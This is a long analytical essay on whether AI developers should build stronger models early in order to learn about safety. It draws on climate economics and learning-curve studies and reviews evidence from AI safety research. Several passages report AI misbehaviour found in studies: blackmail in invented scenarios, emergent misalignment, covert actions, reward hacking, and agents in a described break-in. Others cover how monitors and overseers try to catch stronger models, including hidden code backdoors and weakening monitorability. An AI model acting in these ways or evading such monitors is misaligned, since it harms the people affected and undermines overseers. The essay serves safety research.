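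Schwoon and Tol concluded that the discount rate and the ceiling matter most for timing, followed by inertia, and that learning-by-doing matters little. Their model probably exaggerates the effect of inertia on the first few years, because it lets the planner choose the starting level of abatement without penalty. In the model, learning also reduces the cost of abatement but not the cost of changing quickly.

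Manne and Richels (2004), in *The impact of learning-by-doing on the timing and costs of CO2 abatement*, reached a similar result with a much more detailed model of the energy system. Learning-by-doing greatly reduced costs but had almost no effect on the best timing. Their earlier presentation, *Reducing CO2 Abatement Costs* (2002), explains the assumptions that the cost of a new carbon-free technology falls by 20 percent with every doubling of capacity, down to a floor, and that part of the cost also falls over time regardless of capacity. In the 2002 version, learning reduced the cost of meeting the 550 ceiling by 42 percent with a high floor and 72 percent with a low one.

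Goulder objected that these percentages do not measure the savings from learning caused by climate policy. Much of the saving arises because people in the model adopt clean electricity and learn from it even without a climate policy, which lowers emissions and leaves less to cut. To isolate the effect of the additional learning caused by policy, Manne and Richels would have had to compare their result with a run that included only the learning that happens without one.

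A similar objection applies to Goulder and Mathai. Their scenario with induced progress has more progress than their scenario without it, a point that *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy* (Gerlagh, Kverndokk and Rosendahl, 2007) credits to Pade and Greaker. In the two-period example, a 20 percent fall in later costs reduces early cutting from 2 to 1.67, whether the fall comes from research or from the passage of time. So any expected improvement would produce the delay that Goulder and Mathai attribute to research. Only the teaching value, μΨ_A, is specific to learning-by-doing.

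Gerlagh and his colleagues also showed that part of the contrast between research and learning-by-doing comes from an assumption about policy. Goulder and Mathai's planner can fund exactly the research she wants, so she can develop clean technology first and use it widely later. Real governments find it hard to direct subsidies to the right research inside private firms. If a government can only tax emissions, firms do research only when they expect to sell the resulting equipment before their patents expire. Patents last ten years in the simulations, so firms won't invent clean technology unless they expect customers to start using it within that time.

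Under matching assumptions about returns to scale and the value of knowledge, Gerlagh and his colleagues proved that this research model gives the same best path of taxes and abatement as a learning-by-doing model. In their simulation, the best initial tax is about twice the damage that a ton of emissions does, because the tax must also encourage invention. This gap shrinks as the clean industry matures. The source of learning still matters, partly because it determines which policies can encourage it. If the government can subsidize research directly instead of encouraging it through the tax, clean energy starts slightly lower for the same total damage and catches up around 2040.

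Economists have not settled the dispute. Michael Grubb describes a newer model in which the best level of early investment in clean energy is higher, perhaps much higher, than in a standard model. But he varies inertia and lasting cost reductions together, so we can't tell how much of the increase is due to learning. Coppens and colleagues (2024) surveyed the main models that inform policy and found that the best climate policy differs greatly depending on how a model represents progress.

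The falling costs of solar power and electric vehicles give some support to the case for acting early. Gillingham and Stock (2018) note that these costs fell sharply, arguably in part because subsidies to buyers led manufacturers to learn from experience, although economists still dispute how much experience contributes to such declines.

### The carbon budget and the risk budget

The conclusion that learning-by-doing favors early action does not carry over directly to AI, because in climate policy the learning comes from abatement, which saves the carbon budget. In the top row of the example, suppose that the world would emit 10 units in each period without cuts. In the first period it emits 8 units without induced learning and 7.75 with learning-by-doing, which leaves more of the budget for later.

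In AI, the lessons are supposed to come from building stronger systems, which uses up some of the risk budget. In the earlier example of AI hazard, the planner could learn more only by accepting more hazard in the first period. The value of learning therefore leads an AI planner to use more of her budget early, whereas it leads a climate planner to use less.

The case for waiting reverses in the same way. Suppose society wants to reach a given level of AI capability with the least total hazard, much as Goulder and Mathai's planner wants to meet a ceiling at the lowest cost.

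| What the planner expects | Early carbon emissions | Early AI hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Time or separate research will make the activity cheaper or safer | Higher | Lower |
| Doing the activity now will teach people how to do it better | Lower | Higher |

When the activity to postpone is building frontier models, Wigley and his colleagues' argument about cheaper technology supports caution, although many people read it as a license to keep emitting carbon. Grubb's argument for learning through early use supports front-loading. Someone who favors early climate action because of learning curves can consistently favor slower AI development, since both use less of the budget early.

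A planner who wants to build as much AI as the risk budget permits might build more now if building will be safer later, because the later steps will use up less of the budget.

Goulder and Mathai's ambiguity also applies to AI, where acting early adds risk instead of reducing it. If people learn to build safely by building, each early step is more valuable, but the lessons also make later steps safer, which is a reason to postpone them. The best plan might be to build a little, study it thoroughly and do most of the building once the lessons are available. Learning by doing would justify building more early on only if the further lessons were worth more than this gain from waiting. That becomes less likely as developers build more, because they learn less from each additional step.

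Overestimating learning also has different consequences in the two cases. If a government installs solar panels early and their price fails to fall, it has overpaid, but it has still reduced emissions and has more of its carbon budget left. If developers build early and learn little, society has still used up part of its risk budget. Nature also removes some of the carbon dioxide that people emit, which is one reason economists give for emitting early, but no similar process restores a risk budget.

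The result of Gerlagh and his colleagues suggests another check on the argument for building. An AI company may learn about safety mainly while developing products because investors pay for that work. Its record would then make building look like the source of safety knowledge, even if researchers with other funding could have learned much of it from existing models. A government that can fund research on existing models directly has less reason to accept more building to gain safety knowledge.

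Deploying defences is the AI activity that resembles cutting emissions. When a company monitors its agents or an operator repairs vulnerable software, the work lowers the hazard from existing models, and the people doing it learn what their methods miss. As with solar panels, this learning is a further reason to start early. The inertia that Schwoon and Tol studied probably strengthens the case for starting early, since hospitals and power companies cannot replace their old software in a few weeks. Defences that depend on a stronger model than any that exists are different, because someone must accept the hazard of building that model before the defence can work.

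## Can learning from experience be told apart from learning with time?

Manne and Richels used a version of Wright's law when they assumed that a carbon-free technology gets 20 percent cheaper with every doubling of capacity. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that the cost of building an airplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. People often read this as evidence that builders learn by building. Under a rival rule, a general form of Moore's law about computer chips, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much anyone builds. If Wright's law is right, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, but under the rival rule the cost falls just as fast if the government waits.

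### Two rules that fit the same data

Let c be the cost of one unit, Z the total number ever built and t the time in years. The two rules are

Wright: c = k₁Z^(−b)

Moore: c = k₂e^(−at)

Under Wright's law each doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so a b of 0.32 means a 20 percent fall. Now suppose total output grows exponentially, so that Z = Z₀e^(gt). Then t = ln(Z/Z₀)/g, and putting this into Moore's rule gives

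c = k₂(Z/Z₀)^(−a/g).

This is Wright's law with b = a/g. An industry in which nobody learns anything from building can therefore produce a perfect learning curve.

What's New Under the Sun's *How useful are learning curves, really?* gives an example in which the cost of solar panels falls 20 percent every two years for reasons unrelated to production, and each 20 percent fall in price doubles demand.

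| Year | Cost (1976 = 100) | Total output so far (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 1978 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 1980 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 1982 | 51 | 3.2 |

In this example a is 0.112 and g is 0.347, so a/g is 0.32. A plot of cost against output would show cost falling 20 percent with each doubling of output. But output is rising here because panels are getting cheaper, and building more of them would not lower the cost. The two laws predict different costs only when output departs from its usual growth. If government orders made total output quadruple in two years, cost would fall 36 percent under Wright's law but still 20 percent under Moore's.

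Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each rule to the data before a past date and forecast the costs after it. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind, and the gap between the rules was about a tenth of the variation between technologies. Total output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the fitted b was usually close to a/g. A rule that combined experience and time fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly ahead, and the two rules' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's small lead is weak evidence that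 building causes progress.

### Why fitted learning rates are usually too high

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out what happens when analysts credit the whole fall in cost to experience. In his model, cost falls through both experience and time, at rates b and a. Demand grows by d a year for outside reasons, such as rising incomes, and by a further ε percent for each 1 percent fall in price. When everything grows steadily, someone who compares cost with total output will measure

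B = (a + bd) / (d + aε)

instead of b. Suppose that a is 0.05, b is 0.1, d is 0.1 and ε is 1. Each doubling of output really lowers cost by about 7 percent, but B is 0.4, which implies 24 percent. A planner who trusted that figure would expect more than three times too much from each doubling. The error disappears if nothing improves with time alone (a = 0).

A statistical analysis can include time as a second explanation alongside experience, but the estimates become unstable when output grows exponentially, because experience and time then rise together so closely. In Nordhaus's data, adding a time trend could change the estimated effect of experience more than tenfold.

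B can also be too low. In Nordhaus's formula, this happens if something other than experience, such as more expensive materials, pushes costs up.

### The wartime experiment

To separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, researchers need output to rise and fall for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. Defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders followed the needs of the battlefield. The criterion was "not low costs but victory", according to a War Department review board writing in 1943.

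Production also fell as well as rose. Ford began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut output sharply by the following spring, while the labor needed for each car kept falling. Across the three datasets, experience and time were still correlated, at about 0.6 to 0.86, but less closely than in most earlier studies.

Lafond and his colleagues estimated how much costs fell as experience grew, and treated the remaining steady decline as the effect of time. The percentages per doubling below follow from their estimates.

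| Data | Fall per doubling, ignoring time | Fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share due to experience | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices in branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 46% | 54% |

In all three datasets, ignoring time overstated the effect of experience, as Nordhaus had warned. The labor result held up under most checks. The contract result is fragile, because the effect of experience disappeared when each branch could have its own time trend. However, those estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original estimate. Different assumptions about how much factories had built before the war could raise the share due to time to at most about 70 percent. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand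 Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and time mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

"Experience" includes anything that grew along with a product's output, such as new machinery or research, and Lafond and his colleagues had no data on research spending for individual products. "Time" includes lessons that a factory picked up from other industries, which were also producing at full speed, so some of that progress might have stopped if the whole country had stopped building. The researchers looked for an effect of total war production on individual products and found nothing consistent, which is weak evidence against this kind of spillover.

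These shares are a poor guide to frontier AI, because wartime factories mostly repeated fixed designs. Boeing's Seattle plant built 6,981 B-17 bombers, and the design changed only slightly after the first 134. What's New Under the Sun describes similar learning in a modern car plant, where workers traced a badly fitting part to the plastic in one mold and changed the mix. An AI company learns this way when it runs and monitors one model for months. Training a stronger model changes the product, and the wartime data provide little evidence about what people learn from doing that.

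### AI safety has the same problem

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable AI models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Supporters of "build to learn" could cite this as evidence, but other changes could also explain the improvement. The number of people working full time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, spending on safety grew, and researchers had several more years to work on older problems.

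Suppose developers release one generation of models a year, and the rate of some dangerous failure falls from 16 percent to 8, then 4, then 2. Three explanations fit this record perfectly, but they imply different failure rates if the pace of releases changes.

| Cause of the improvement | Failure rate now | After a one-year pause | After a year with two new generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building new generations | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
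| Time and research on existing models | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Both equally | 2% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

The test for front-loading depends on c − w, which is how much more is learned by building than by waiting. This record is consistent with building having caused all of the improvement or none of it.

Some of the improvement may come from models becoming more capable rather than from developers learning how to make them safer. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks with their general capability and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores rose with both.

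Protection against deliberate misuse shows a different pattern. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), an expert needed 10 minutes to get around one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for a system released six months later. Yet in data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort companies put into them, which counts against the idea that they improve automatically as models get stronger. But the companies might not have known where to put their effort without having built and run capable models.

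Economists who study AI research face a similar problem. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data from four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024 to test whether researchers' work can substitute for computing power. It substitutes easily in one model but hardly at all in another, which allows for experiments that grow along with frontier models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still calls the evidence mixed. The 2025 paper proposes randomized trials to settle the question.

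### How researchers could separate building from waiting

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* counts how many of 521 safety contributions used frontier models, but this count cannot show what researchers would have found without those models. That requires comparing groups with and without access. Comparing company researchers with academics would be misleading, because companies also have more money, staff and computing power. Instead, a developer could randomly choose half of a group of outside safety teams to study its newest model while the rest work on the previous one, then test both groups' methods on a later model that neither had seen.

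The UK AI Security Institute has already compared groups in this way to measure danger. It found that people without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

Suppose the teams with access find methods that would cut later hazard by 50 percent, and the others find methods that would cut it by 20 percent, a difference of 30 percentage points. In the earlier two-period example, building early had to add 40 points to be worth the risk, so a 30-point gain would not be enough. The groups in the lottery would have to keep their results from each other, since leaks would make access look less valuable. Both groups should also be free to use the new model as a research assistant. Otherwise, the trial would measure the value of the model's help along with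 the value of studying it.

An actual pause would separate time from capability, much as the fall in orders did for Ford's armored cars. Researchers could record how fast safety measures improve before, during and after it. The reason for the pause matters, though. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run after the Hugging Face break-in, when it was also tightening its monitoring, so any improvement might have come from alarm over the break-in. A delay caused by a shortage of chips or electricity would be better evidence. Even then, a short pause might make waiting look more effective than it is, because researchers would still be working through questions raised by the last models built.

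Testing the same safety method across model sizes is cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar in a study of persuasion, giving open models of different sizes the same additional training to isolate the effect of scale. Safety researchers could develop one method on a small model and another on a large one, then test both on every size. If the small model's method protects the large model almost as well as the large model's own method does, researchers did not need the large model to discover it. They would still need a large model for the test, but they could use an existing one. The result might not hold for models stronger than those tested.

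Developers could also register forecasts before training a stronger model. They would state what they expect to learn, how much that knowledge will reduce some measurable danger and by when, and how much of that reduction they would expect without the new model. Nobody can measure the hazard of catastrophe directly, so they would have to use substitutes, such as how often agents escape from a sandbox or how long an expert needs to defeat a safeguard. Supporters of waiting would register their own forecasts.

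If development continues at its usual pace, both sides may forecast equally well, as Wright's and Moore's laws usually do. Their forecasts help tell them apart when the pace changes. Speeding up to learn this would use more of the risk budget, whereas slowing down would mainly delay AI's benefits. Developers can run the lottery and the tests across sizes on models that already exist.

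## How much AI safety research has needed the most capable models?

No one has run such trials yet, so the evidence consists of what AI companies report from their own experience and what safety researchers have published. In 2023, the companies argued for working with the strongest models. In 2026, a researcher checked their argument against several hundred papers and blog posts.

### What companies and critics claimed in 2023

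The fullest version of the claim is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company wrote that safety research on frontier systems was necessary and that this was a major reason for its own existence. It granted that experiments on small models could have been enough in principle, and gave four reasons for thinking they weren't:

- Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level.
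- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticize and revise its answers according to written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.
- The models that worry people most are future ones, so researchers need to know how methods and behaviour change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce compelling evidence of it.

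These reasons justify different amounts of building. Researchers who want to try Constitutional AI need a model above a certain size, but they can keep using it once they have it. To see how a method's effects change with scale, they need models of several sizes, but these can all be old. They need a model stronger than any existing one only if they want to study a problem that no existing model shows, or prove a danger that no existing model poses.

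Anthropic also expected large models to differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways. That gives researchers more to discover but also raises the step hazard. The company acknowledged a difficult trade-off, since research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave careful researchers working on outdated systems. Critics replied that a company that adds to a race for the sake of its research should be very sure the research requires doing so.

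Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a looser claim the same year in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called it "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is weak evidence that the work needed those models, because a company that always works on its newest models will do most of its best work on them even if older ones would have been good enough.

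Altman also wanted to release a series of gradually stronger models, so that society could adjust while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI still held this view when it published *How we think about safety and alignment*, which describes "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". But a company needs stronger models for this kind of learning only when it has learned most of what it can from deploying the current ones.

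A company can also need frontier models for competitive reasons. *The Checklist*, written from inside Anthropic, argues that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. Anthropic could lose that access by running short of computing power, botching a major training run or missing an important technical change, all of which would put it behind other developers. If all developers stopped advancing at the same time, none would fall behind, and each could still study its best model. Anthropic may therefore be right that it has to keep up while others advance, even if safety research as a whole would do well without anyone advancing.

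Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, took the opposing side in a 2023 essay for Time. He wrote that capabilities were running "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and even of a basic understanding of what happens inside the models. His view and Anthropic's are often set against each other, but both could be true. Safety research might need strong models and still fall further behind every year, because developers build new ones faster than researchers can study them. The two views conflict only when researchers must choose between a stronger model and more time with the models they have.

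### Amodei's argument about extra time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. He said the models of that period could not act coherently as agents, or deceive, cheat or hack to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By contrast, he called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

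This argument supports both building in the past and slowing down now. Its premise is that safety research becomes more productive as the models available for study become more capable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a month of research on the models of 2023 would have removed 1 percent of the remaining later hazard, and that a month on today's models removes 5 percent. A year of extra study would have removed about 11 percent then and would remove about 46 percent now. A planner who accepted similar figures could consistently have opposed a pause in 2023 and favored slowing down in 2026.

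Someone could use this argument to put off slowing down forever, because the models of 2028 will presumably be better research subjects than those of 2026, just as those of 2026 are better than those of 2023. Amodei therefore needs a reason to stop at this point, and he finds one in the Hugging Face break-in, where agents already showed the kind of behaviour that researchers most want to understand. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, existing models give researchers much of what they need, while the danger of building more capable ones is growing.

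His claim about 2023 is harder to defend. *We're not ready*, an essay from that year, favored an immediate worldwide pause and already explained what to do with the time. It argued that protecting people from advanced AI would require information security that could take years to build and scientific breakthroughs in alignment that nobody could schedule. A company can improve its security against theft without waiting for models that can deceive.

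By Amodei's own reasoning, a pause in 2023 would have given interpretability research some of the time it lacked. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in 2025, he wrote that he expected tools for inspecting the inner workings of models to become reliable within 5 to 10 years, but feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He added that scientists could study many parts of the problem without huge computing resources, and that a lead of even one or two years could decide whether the tools were ready in time.

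The history of that research partly supports both sides. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers learned to identify concepts such as "car" and "wheel" inside models that recognize images. In 2021, Anthropic's team worked out some of the basic mathematics for language models. Neither advance required models nearly as capable as today's. But the team later found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model released in 2024, and used an AI system to help label them. If a lasting pause had begun in 2023, the team would not have had that model, though they could have applied the same method to older ones.

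Anthropic and OpenAI both left open the possibility of slowing down when they argued for frontier research. In 2023 Anthropic described a scenario in which alignment proved so difficult that it might make sense to halt AI progress while safety research continued. OpenAI expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. When Amodei called for pacing in 2026, Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

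They still disagree with others about how much time is necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. The disagreement is partly about how low the risk must be, since a year or two of study could greatly reduce it and still leave it far too high.

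The general case for more time doesn't depend on Amodei's view of 2023. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage will be safe. He adds that the amount of time would still matter if AI systems did most of the safety research. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

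### What 477 pieces of research needed

The study of 521 safety contributions mentioned in the previous section is the most direct attempt to test these claims. Its author took papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025 from three annual reviews of technical AI safety research. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each one to judge how much its central result depended on strong AI models, and found enough evidence to score 477.

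The scale has four levels, and an example of each makes the differences clearer.

1. The result needed no AI model. One paper defined reward hacking mathematically. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on the measure of success without doing what its designers wanted.
2. Models below the frontier were enough. One team developed a defence against unforeseen failures and showed that it worked on Llama-2-7B and two still weaker models.
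3. Stronger models helped, but the researchers also established the main result on weaker ones. In one set of experiments, leading models tried to blackmail people in an invented scenario, and so did DeepSeek-R1, which the author counts as below the frontier.
4. The result needed a frontier model. OpenAI trained o1, then one of the most capable models, to reason about written safety rules before it answered.

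A paper reaches the fourth level only if its authors could not have established the central result without a frontier model. The table's first column combines the two lowest levels.

| Group | No strong model needed | Stronger models helped | Frontier model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored work | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Top quarter by citations per year | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Work involving frontier AI companies | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
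| Work by other known institutions | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

Only 13 of the 477 contributions depended on frontier models, far fewer than we would expect if safety research generally needed them. Seven of those 13 were among the most cited quarter. Stronger models still improved about a third of the work and nearly half of the most cited work, which is evidence against the claim that they contribute little to safety research.

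The differences between fields were larger still. All 43 contributions in theory scored at the two lowest levels, as did 86.5 percent of the 104 in interpretability. In evaluation, which measures what models can do and how they behave, stronger models helped with 62.5 percent of the work. Control and monitoring had the largest share of work that depended on frontier models, at 8.9 percent. Researchers in that field design ways to supervise models that may be working against them, and they can't test a safeguard properly on a model too weak to get around it.

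Whether safety research needs the most capable models depends on the kind of research, so a pause would affect some researchers much more than others. Theorists would hardly notice, and most interpretability researchers could carry on with the models they have. People who evaluate new capabilities would have less to do once they had thoroughly examined the existing models.

Highly cited papers also tended to use a wider range of models. Among 330 papers for which the author could identify the kinds of models involved, 64 percent used both open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones, compared with 72 percent of highly cited papers. Highly cited papers were half as likely to use only open models (13 percent versus 26 percent) and slightly more likely to use only closed models that companies offer to customers (12 percent versus 8 percent). This fits Anthropic's argument that researchers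 need to see how behaviour changes from one model to another, though they can make many of those comparisons with existing models.

### How much weight the scores can bear

A language model made these judgments, and the checks on them were limited. The author had it score the same 100 contributions under three versions of the instructions. It placed none at the highest level of dependence under the standard and stricter versions, and five under a version that counted dependence more readily. Frontier dependence is therefore rare under all three, but the exact figure of 2.7 percent deserves little confidence.

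The author also scored ten contributions by hand and agreed with the model on five. All five disagreements were about whether stronger models had helped or weaker ones had been enough. The model gave the higher score in four of them, so the estimated share of work that stronger models helped may be too high. Neither the author nor the model placed any of the ten in the most important category, so the check doesn't show how reliable the model's scores are there.

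The selection of papers causes a bigger problem. The reviews cover public work, so they miss research that companies keep to themselves, where the author expects to find the most frontier-dependent work. Researchers also choose questions they can answer with the models available to them. A university team without access to an unreleased model won't propose a study that requires one, so the paper it does write will look as if the team never needed that model.

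The gap between company research and other research is consistent with this explanation, but it rests on only nine frontier-dependent contributions in one group and three in the other. The low scores within company research are more informative. Company researchers had the best access to the most capable models, yet nearly half of their contributions scored at the two lowest levels, which means the work did not require that access.

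Even perfect scores would not measure how much each contribution improved safety. If the 13 frontier-dependent contributions each reduced later hazard ten times as much as the average of the other 464, they would account for 22 percent of the total reduction. If each reduced it 36 times as much, they would account for half. Ratios of that size are possible in a field where many papers influence nobody and a few change how companies train their models. Citations are a poor measure of a contribution's effect on safety, since papers from famous companies attract attention for other reasons. Work involving frontier companies made up 36 percent of the contributions with known affiliations but 52 percent of the highly cited ones.

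Much of the published research could have gone ahead without a stronger model. For the test of front-loading, the study is therefore mainly a reason to expect a substantial w, the share of later hazard that learning would remove even without the extra early risk. The study can't show how large w is, or whether the few results that did need frontier models would add enough to c to justify the risk of getting them early.

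### Using old models that were once new

Between 2019 and 2022, 88 percent of the contributions needed no strong model. That figure dropped to 61 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 61 and 65 percent since. The share that stronger models helped nearly tripled in 2023. The author thinks this is probably because capable chat models arrived and researchers began to experiment on them. Over the following two years, the frontier-dependent share fell from 6.5 to 1.9 percent, although the later figure is only five of 268 contributions.

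Some of the drop in 2023 may come from how the author found the papers. The reviews date from 2023 onward, so they include older work only if the reviewers still considered it worth listing, and theory may stay relevant longer than experiments on obsolete models. Growth in evaluation research could also have lowered the average without any change within each field. But chat models probably made some difference, because researchers could not have studied how such models deceive or flatter their users before they existed.

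If chat models did cause the change, the low frontier-dependent share understates how much safety research has depended on earlier advances in capability. The scores are relative to the best models available at the time of each paper, so research that depends on a two-year-old model counts as not needing a frontier model, even if that model was the most capable when it was released.

The 2025 blackmail experiments, for example, included older, weaker models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3, both of which had been among the most capable in the world in 2024. The author could therefore conclude that the experiments had not needed the frontier models of 2025, though they had needed models well beyond the frontier of 2022. The research that now scores highest will also become possible on models behind the frontier. OpenAI needed a frontier model in 2024 to show that reasoning about safety rules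 worked, but many researchers could repeat the experiment today on non-frontier models.

Research can depend heavily on past advances even if it rarely needs the newest model. Suppose researchers plan 100 studies each year. Three need a model released that year, 12 need one released the year before, and 20 need one released two years before. The other 65 can use older models or none. A count like the one from 2026 would put the share of work that depends on the frontier at only 3 percent. If developers stopped releasing stronger models, researchers would be unable to do 3 of that year's studies in the first year of the pause, 15 in the second and 35 in the third.

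With numbers like these, a one-year pause would set safety research back very little, but a long one would set it back a good deal. The extra year or two that Amodei proposes would do relatively little harm. Lifland's many years might do more, although he is mostly asking for slower development, which would still produce new models from time to time. Nobody has measured the real delays. A researcher could estimate them by finding the weakest model on which each published result held and checking how old that model was when the result was published. The 2026 dataset already records the publication date and the models used for most of the papers.

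This kind of dependence also gives little support to front-loading. It suggests that safety researchers will eventually want stronger models, so a permanent halt would hold back their work. But slower development would still provide those models, and it would delay the danger too. Building faster helps only if the lessons arrive earlier relative to the danger, and it may do the opposite. Suppose researchers need two years to learn what they can about safety from a new model. If developers release a stronger generation every year, they will have released two more by the time researchers finish studying the first. If they release one every two years, researchers can finish studying each generation by the time the next one appears, though some of what they learn may not help protect people from it.

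## Do safety lessons from today's models hold for stronger ones?

Two more years of study are worth little if the findings apply only to the models studied. Gan assumed full transfer in his main scenario, so no safety knowledge is lost when a stronger model arrives. In that case a method developed now helps with every later model, and waiting is cheap because researchers can do so much on the models they have. If transfer is low, they must repeat the work on each new generation, and much of what they learned early is wasted, whether they learned it by building or by waiting. (Transfer also affects the best date for a pause, since lessons learned long before the danger have more time to go stale.)

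Low transfer is only a partial reason to build the next model early, even though that model is closer to the dangerous one. Suppose the dangerous model is two generations away, and a research program would cut the hazard of whichever model it studied by 60 percent. If a fraction ρ of the benefit survives each new generation, studying today's model cuts the dangerous model's hazard by 60ρ² percent. Building the next model early and studying that one cuts it by 60ρ percent.

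| Transfer per generation | Cut from studying today's model | Cut from studying the next model | Gain from building early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 90% | 49% | 54% | 5 points |
| 50% | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| 10% | 1% | 6% | 5 points |

The gain is largest when half the knowledge carries over, and even then it falls well short of the 40 points that front-loading needed in the two-period example. When transfer is high, the old model is good enough to study, and when it is very low, lessons from the new model soon stop applying too. But these figures assume that research is equally productive on both models, which Amodei would dispute. If studying today's model taught nothing, building early at 90 percent transfer would gain the full 54 points. The case for building early therefore requires both that old models teach researchers little and that lessons from new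 ones last.

### What has carried over between models

Emergent misalignment, a failure in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general, appears in models of very different sizes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same failure by training models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. They found it in three families of open models, including one model with only half a billion parameters.

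Researchers without access to a leading company's models can therefore study this failure. But researchers first noticed it in a large model and then looked for it in small ones. This supports waiting less strongly than if they had discovered it in a small model and later confirmed it in a large one.

Alignment training has also worked on more than one model. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini, roughly thirtyfold in each. It is less clear what the training changed, since *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from September 2025, notes that part of the improvement reflected the models' awareness that they were being tested.

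Interpretability methods carry over in a more limited way. The technique that found millions of concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet had first worked on much smaller models, but researchers have to refit it to each new model. Further training may also change how a model represents a concept, so that a detector built earlier misses it. Researchers don't yet know how much this happens.

Lessons about oversight are harder to carry over to stronger models, because people will probably use weaker models they trust to supervise stronger ones they don't. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) modeled supervision as a contest between players of unequal strength, rated on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent has about one chance in eleven of winning. At that gap, the overseer succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debates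 but only 10 percent of the time when it had to spot a backdoor hidden in code. Success rates fell further as the supervised systems got stronger.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports more encouraging results. A weak monitor given more computing time caught more of a strong agent's misbehaviour, especially if it could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped.

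These results may already be going out of date. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misbehaviour, using tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs on models before release. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### When a good score comes from weakness

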